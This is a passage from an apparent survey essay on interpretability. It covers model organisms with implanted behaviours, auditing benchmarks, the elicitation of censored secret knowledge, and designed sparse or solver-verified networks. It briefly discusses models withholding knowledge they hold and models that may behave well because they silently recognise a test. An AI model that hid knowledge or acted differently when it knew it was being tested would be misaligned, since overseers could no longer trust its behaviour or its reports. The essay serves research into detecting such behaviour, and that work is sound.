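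One way to limit the damage is to move the weights part of the way back towards the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights.

In one model with the age bias, the bias stayed about as frequent when q was lowered from 1 to 0.8 and became too rare only at 0.6 or below. Medical accuracy and natural reasoning recovered as q fell. The researchers advise against routinely mixing in chat data because it changed how the models reasoned. With one chat dataset, for instance, 11.1% of the reasoning was in bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% in the original. Their medical models had almost no readable trace even without mixing, so narrow training doesn't always leave one.

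These measures of realism all compare a model organism with the model it came from. They can show that fine-tuning did unnecessary damage, but not that the implanted behaviour works like one that arose by accident.

### Fruit flies, yeast and fine-tuned models

Biologists who study flies to learn about other species also need a reason to think their results carry over. Levy and Currie (2015), in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, argue that a fruit fly usually stands in for other animals in a different way from how a theoretical model, such as a set of equations, stands in for what it describes. Vito Volterra, for example, wrote equations for predators and prey to explain why predatory fish had prospered when fishing stopped during the First World War. He chose which features of real fish to include, and could apply his results to the Adriatic because he knew which features the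 equations shared with it. Webb's and Datteri's robots are models in much the same sense as Volterra's equations.

A fruit fly is instead a specimen, a sample from a larger group. Biologists can extrapolate from it without matching it feature by feature with every other species, because species inherit mechanisms from common ancestors or because other evidence shows that the group is fairly uniform. When Hodgkin and Huxley worked out how nerve impulses travel in squid, for instance, researchers already knew that sodium and potassium had similar effects in frogs and crustaceans.

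A fine-tuned language model can also represent a wider group of models. A model fine-tuned from Llama shares most of what it has learned with other models fine-tuned from Llama, so a discovery about how it continues repeated text may well apply to them. For models without a common origin, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points to evidence that several circuits developed similarly in Pythia models of different sizes.

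Researchers implant a behaviour in a fine-tuned model because it resembles one they worry about. The model doesn't share that behaviour with its relatives by descent. In this respect, it is like the yeast in an experiment that Levy and Currie describe. To study how multicellular life might have begun, biologists selected yeast for large size until it formed clumps of many cells. Although the yeast was a living organism, it served as a theoretical model, because the conclusions weren't especially about yeast. If an implanted behaviour works in the same way, extrapolating from it requires an argument that it matches the behaviour that arises on its own in the respects that affect the interpretability tool.

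Other philosophers reject Levy and Currie's distinction. Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, argues that ordinary model organisms also represent their targets, and that an inference needs a suitable rule for translating the organism's properties into the target's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), Sartori thinks researchers have to justify the accuracy of such claims case by case. On both views, then, somebody has to show which properties of an implanted behaviour carry over to behaviours that arise on their own.

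The encyclopedia also describes a problem similar to that of narrow training. Laboratories breed and house mice under standard conditions so that experiments are repeatable, but this can make the mice less representative. Some researchers now re-expose them to microbes to make them better models of human disease. Mixing ordinary text into fine-tuning data has a similar purpose.

### The extrapolator's circle

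Researchers can't easily show that an organism is a good substitute for a target that nobody can study directly. They need to know that the two are alike in the relevant ways, but if they already knew how the target worked, they wouldn't need the organism. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, explains Steel's solution, which is to compare only selected stages of the mechanism. The main example is aflatoxin, a poison that causes cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. Researchers couldn't deliberately expose people to it, so they had to decide which animal was the better guide. The first stage of metabolism was similar in all three species. At the second stage, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, but rats and humans did not. Human cells also resembled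 rat cells in how the poison damaged their DNA. Researchers could therefore establish that the rat was the better model for this purpose without tracing the whole path from poison to cancer in a person.

The method works only if researchers compare the stages where an important difference is likely. Mice would have looked like good models to anyone who checked only the first stage. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, which compares this method with three others, concludes that extrapolation is more reliable when it establishes more directly that the mechanisms are similar.

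To know that a tool which finds implanted flattery would also find accidental flattery, researchers need to know that the two are similar inside the network. But to check this, they would first have to find a case of accidental flattery and work out how it arises, which is what they need the tool for.

Steel's method suggests checking a single stage instead. For a tool that relies on a constant trace of the training subject, that stage is the average activation difference on ordinary text. A company has its own model from before and after each round of training, so it can measure this difference without knowing about any hidden behaviour. If there is no readable trace, the tool's successes on models that had one are little evidence that it will work on the company's model. Minder and colleagues made a comparison of this kind and found that chatbot training leaves little or no trace, which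 matters for any tool that depends on one.

A readable trace in the company's model would not prove that the implanted behaviour is a good substitute for an accidental one. The trace might come from some harmless part of the training, and an accidental behaviour might leave no trace of its own. It is easier to show with this test that a substitute is bad than that it is good.

### Tests on behaviours that nobody implanted for research

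A more direct approach is to try the tools on behaviours that researchers did not create, but somebody has to know the right answer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by using models from Chinese developers, who train them to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The developers added the censorship deliberately, but not to test interpretability tools. The models sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the information they usually withhold.

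Casademunt and colleagues asked two Qwen models 90 questions and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. Two of the most reliable ways to get true answers were to have the models continue plain text outside the chat format and to show them examples of truthful answers, but no method removed all the falsehoods.

Text continuation was also the best method on AuditBench, so the implanted behaviours were a good guide in this respect. But the agreement may depend on where the information came from. On AuditBench, the method worked mainly on models trained on documents, and Qwen probably learned the censored facts from documents too.

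The researchers also tried to detect the falsehoods with linear probes, which worked well even though their training data was unrelated to the censored subjects. This is evidence that an interpretability tool can detect dishonesty that nobody implanted for a test. But asking the censored model to judge its own answers worked about as well, so the probes' main advantage was that they needed less compute.

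Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, got a much less encouraging result for tools that read activations. They collected surprising behaviours from ordinary conversations and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. In one example, Gemma was explaining a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, the results run from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The original input names had misled it, since it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

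The researchers then showed another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Claude could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in words. None of the three improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The researchers got the same result when two other models made the predictions, and after an AI agent spent a night trying to improve how the tools were used.

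Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to where the cause lies. In a narrowly fine-tuned model, a tool may reveal a concept absent from the prompt, such as the secret word in a guessing game, whereas in the natural cases the cause was in the prompt. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never a connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the tool that describes activations reported such a connection only 0.6% of the time.

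The explanation is plausible, but the tasks differed too, not only the origin of the behaviour. Auditors of model organisms usually have to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas Claude already knew the behaviour and had to judge a possible cause. A tool might help with discovering a behaviour but not with judging its cause, whether or not the behaviour was implanted. The contrast is also less sharp for sparse autoencoders, which helped little with AuditBench's implanted behaviours.

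The experiment also did not cover every kind of interpretability. The tools could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment that Claude was supposed to predict. The researchers also selected behaviours whose causes they could establish by editing a prompt. Auditors most need interpretability when no such edit exists, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their task is a substitute for such cases, but argue that some substitute with known answers is unavoidable.

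### The case for implanting behaviours anyway

Implanted behaviours allow controlled comparisons that natural ones rarely do. Szablewski and colleagues could show that the training method matters because they had several models with the same origin and behaviour. If a tool fails on a behaviour found in a released model, researchers usually have no version of the model that differs in only one respect to help them explain the failure. Public model organisms also let different groups test their tools on the same models and check each other's results.

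Researchers who implant behaviours know that the usual methods are limited. The models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) learned their secrets in a single round of fine-tuning, and the paper acknowledges that secrets might arise differently in a long, multi-stage training process. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench with several training methods because they knew that some could make auditing unusually easy. A tool that works across all the methods is less likely to depend on a quirk of one.

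All of AuditBench's models got their behaviours from narrow training added to a finished model. Even if the training methods vary, a tool could pass on every model by relying on something common to such training. Szablewski and colleagues recommend adding distilled models and, where possible, integrated ones. They also recommend that benchmark makers match how often the models show a behaviour and report that frequency.

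Controlled models could also help explain why the tools failed on Karvonen and colleagues' natural behaviours. The model that brings up submarines in military conversations has an implanted behaviour whose trigger is in the prompt. Researchers could ask Claude, with and without the tools, whether removing the military setting would stop the model from mentioning submarines, then repeat the test on the integrated version. If the tools helped only with the narrowly trained version, they probably failed on natural behaviours because of how those behaviours got into the network. If they helped with neither version, the cause would more likely be the question Claude was asked.

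## Networks designed so that their circuits can be read or checked

Several researchers have designed networks whose mechanisms people can read, or even prove things about, instead of trying to explain ordinary networks. This approach avoids extrapolating from hand-built networks to ordinary ones. Most of the designed networks still learn from data. Their designers limit the form a mechanism can take, but training determines the mechanism itself, so there is no known correct mechanism to check an interpretation against, and people can still misread the result.

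### Transformers that convert to Python

An early version is the Transformer Program, from Friedman, Wettig and Chen's *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). Tracr turns a program that somebody has written into a transformer. Friedman and colleagues wanted to train a transformer and get a program out of it, so they restricted the architecture until every part corresponded to a piece of code:

- The residual stream consists of named variables, each with its own dimensions. Every component reads particular variables and writes a new one.
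- An attention head has a rule that pairs each possible query with one possible key. It copies a value from the nearest position that matches. Another kind of head counts the matches.
- An MLP layer is a lookup table.

Gradient descent can't choose directly between separate options, so during training each component uses a mixture of the possible variables and rules. The mixture gradually narrows to a single choice. Software then converts the finished network into Python code that computes the same function.

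The narrowing can destroy what the network has learned. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained a network that got 90.5% of additions right while it still used mixtures, but the program they extracted from it at that point got 14.2% right.

A program that passes its tests can still contain mistakes. One of Lee and colleagues' programs reports how often each symbol occurs in an input of up to seven symbols, and it was right on every sampled test. Lee and colleagues then used a solver, which either finds an input that meets stated conditions or proves that there is none. The solver found that the program outputs "six" when the input is seven 4s. The error is visible in the code, where the program counts to seven correctly but its list of possible answers stops at six, because no training example required a seven.

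Another network of the same design failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs. A test of 2,000 inputs chosen uniformly at random would miss all 42 failures 78% of the time. After the researchers added training examples with larger counts, five retrained networks were correct on every possible input.

Code can also be readable line by line and still be hard to understand. A program that ranks symbols by frequency had 96 learned components and more than 2,000 lines. On one input, it correctly counted four 4s but gave 4 as its second answer when it should have given 3. Without that count, 3 scored slightly higher than 4 (15.894 to 15.797), but the count lowered the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445, so the program chose 4. Lee and colleagues could explain this error, but they did not recover the whole ranking algorithm.

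### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the number of connections instead of the kinds of operation. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training, until the sparsest models kept about 1 in 1,000. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point. With so few connections, a network is less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

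Researchers at OpenAI trained the models to predict Python code. To isolate circuits, they wrote 20 tasks that each had two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained an on/off switch for every node, which could be a neuron, an attention channel, or a single dimension through which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They held nodes that were off at their average activation. The training favoured small circuits, and they kept the smallest one with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

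The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with ordinary, mostly nonzero weights) that predicted code equally well. Some of this difference arises because Gao and colleagues measure size mainly by counting connections, meaning nonzero weights between two nodes. If ten dimensions feed ten neurons, a dense model has about 100 connections between them, while a sparse model may have only a few.

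In *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on small models of simple stories, measuring circuit size in nodes rather than connections. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. So the advantage doesn't come only from counting connections, but it varies with the task.

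Individual weights are also easier to interpret in sparse models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. In one of Gao and colleagues' models, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled had a rule that reliably worked on new text, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. In a closer comparison, between two models with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the dense one. Most of the nonzero weights still had no such rule, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does.

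Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable dense ones, partly because current chips are designed to multiply dense matrices. Removing more weights from a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. In a comment on Gao's announcement of the work on the AI Alignment Forum (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

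### Misreading a sparse network

A sparse network is easier to read, but its pruned circuits can still be wrong. Drori invented a nonsense task in which a model must follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned the task. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

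In another task, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with a pronoun for the first person. The two people always had different genders in the examples used for pruning, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits did this, and they failed when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have been doing something else. Some nodes also changed roles, including one that was active on male names in the full model and on female names in the pruned circuit.

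Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training. He set pruned nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, but he suspects that using averages might have made the circuits more faithful. Gao and colleagues also checked that removing a circuit from the intact model ruins the model's performance, and they tested three of their explanations by hand. But they acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, the stricter test that exposed the gaps in the induction-head account. A how-actually explanation of a sparse network is therefore easier to find, but researchers still have to test it on the intact network.

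### Claims a solver can check

A more demanding approach is to prove that a circuit does what people say it does. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, defines four claims that a solver can check:

- **Agreement:** the circuit makes the same choice as a reference program on every input in a stated domain.
- **Necessity:** for each connection, there is an input on which removing it changes the circuit's choice.
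- **Invariance:** changes that should be irrelevant to the task don't change the choice.
- **Robustness:** no change below a stated size to the final residual stream can change the choice.

Take agreement for a circuit that closes quotations. The domain D contains 1,280 prompts, half of which need a single mark and half a double one. The reference program P returns the kind of mark that opened the quotation. The verifier looks for a counterexample:

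Is there an x in D such that circuit(x) ≠ P(x)?

In Somani's final circuit, a short program computes the head's attention from the prompt alone. The MLP neurons multiply positive inputs by one number and negative inputs by another, so the verifier needs only the sign of each input to pick the right multiplier. It can then calculate the scores for the two quotation marks in exact fractions and compare the higher-scoring mark with P's answer. The two matched on all 1,280 prompts, which proves the claim for D. The proof does not cover other prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside D.

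Somani grants that trying every prompt is enough to check agreement on a finite list, but robustness can't be checked this way because there are infinitely many small changes to the residual stream. Suppose the readout weights for the two marks differ by 2, −1 and 1 in three dimensions. Changing each dimension by at most ε can then reduce the correct mark's lead by at most 4ε. If the lead is 0.06, no change smaller than 0.015 can reverse the choice. For Somani's circuit, the smallest such limit over all the prompts was 0.01515, above the required 0.01.

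A failed check can be just as informative. Somani also proposed a short program to explain how one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models tracks quotes. The program matched every example in the dataset, but the solver found an input on which it and the circuit disagreed. Given an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark, the program chose a double quotation mark and the circuit chose a single one.

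### Why Somani had to build the circuit

Somani first tried to find circuits in a dense model the size of GPT-2 small and prove claims about them. This failed partly because ordinary attention multiplies two input-dependent quantities, which makes the solver's formulas intractable at that size. The circuits were also inexact. One for closing brackets was right on all the prompts used to select it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A second attempt got 255 of 256. A third got all 512 of its new prompts right, but only by keeping all 144 attention heads. By then, the circuit for quotation marks had 17 connections and missed one prompt in 512. A single miss refutes a claim about every input, although most interpretability researchers would count that result as a success.

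Next, Somani replaced two attention heads in the quotation circuit with short programs and retrained the whole model. The retrained model gave the right answers, but it gave the same answers when he removed both programs. The original model got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right without the two heads, so it had another way to produce the answers before the retraining.

He then froze everything except the weights that determine what the program heads read and write. Removing the heads now leaves exactly the same model as before the adjustment, so the training can't have added a way around them. One of the two heads proved unnecessary. The final circuit's three connections run from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, from there to the remaining program head, and from that head to the output. All four claims hold for this circuit, and the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose only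 from 24.67 to 25.57.

The proof applies to the circuit with the rest of the model turned off. The full model still has the backup route, and it gets 1,256 prompts right even with both program heads removed. Similarly, in the invented network, a solver would certify that B alone matches the program "multiply x by 4" on every input, although A supplies most of the score when the whole network runs.

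Proofs also take much longer as inputs get longer when a solver has to consider every possible input. For one of Lee and colleagues' Transformer Programs, checking all inputs of seven tokens took about 100 minutes. For eight tokens, the solver had not finished after eight hours, so the researchers ran the program on every input instead.

### Bridges to ordinary networks

Gao and colleagues tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside it, with a bridge before every attention and MLP layer to translate activations between the two models. The training rewarded accurate translation. It also rewarded matching the dense model's output when a run started in one model, crossed a bridge and finished in the other.

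They then chose a node in a sparse circuit, measured how its activation differed between two prompts, and used the bridge to add the corresponding change to the dense model. Using the node for quotation mark type made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. Using a node that separates "while True", which needs a colon, from "return True", which needs a new line, had a weaker effect in the intended direction.

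These experiments show that researchers can use the sparse model to find a direction that matters in the dense one, but not that the dense model finds and copies the quotation mark in the same way. The mixed runs are closer to evidence of that because they resemble a substitution test, but training adjusted the sparse layers until the runs worked. A sparse layer could therefore supply what the next dense layer needs and still compute it differently.

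Predicting failures can provide evidence about dense models without a bridge. One sparse circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it writes two when the average exceeds 0.1. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, so the circuit should fail on long nested lists. The full sparse model did fail on them, and so did similarly capable dense models. This is some evidence that the dense models average too, but it is limited because a model could lose track of brackets in long lists for many other reasons. Checking whether a dense model's internal signal shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the text would be more informative.

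Another way to connect the two kinds of network is to start with an ordinary model and make it sparser. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained models of up to 7 billion parameters to use as few attention links between tokens as possible while predicting text about as well as before. The models kept less than 0.5% of the links, and their circuits needed up to four times fewer heads. But on two tasks in GPT-2, only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after. The retraining had partly reorganised the computation, so the sparse circuit is an unreliable guide to the original one.

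Sheng and Fu found that dense and sparse circuits overlapped about as much as chance would predict. This suggests the same caution, although those two networks were also trained separately. In one pair of examples, both networks broadly read the relevant tokens and then raised the score of the next proof step, but they used different components. A sparse model may therefore be a better guide to the general steps in a dense model than to the components that carry them out.

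### A useful network or a different subject?

Gao and colleagues value sparse models mainly for what they suggest about other networks, so the bridges matter a great deal. They would like to build a series of sparse models up to the capability of GPT-3 and learn which patterns recur in their circuits, so that researchers know what to look for in larger models. They also suggest training a bridged sparse model on one important kind of behaviour, such as deception. In the post *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, Gao calls having to pretrain models for interpretability "a downside of our approach", but accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean.

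If people use a designed network in place of an ordinary one, they don't need to show that findings about it carry over to ordinary networks. This argument is weak for a task like counting symbols, because anyone who can write the reference program could run that instead of the network. It is stronger for a model like Somani's, which still predicts ordinary text and has one small part that people have verified.

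The objection is that someone who wants to know why a released model refused a request learns little from a different model whose refusal would have had different causes. Draye and colleagues write that they don't aim to preserve the original model's circuits, and Somani says that the proofs don't apply to the unmodified model.

The objection matters less for developers who haven't yet released a model, because they could release the redesigned version and explain that. Draye and colleagues' method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's loss only from 2.25 to about 2.29. But it simplifies only the attention patterns, and the MLP layers can remain as hard to interpret as before. Somani's proofs cover a choice between two quotation marks on 1,280 prompts, and Gao and colleagues' sparser weights require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Nobody has yet built a network that is broadly readable,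 efficient enough to use and capable enough to replace the ones people worry about.
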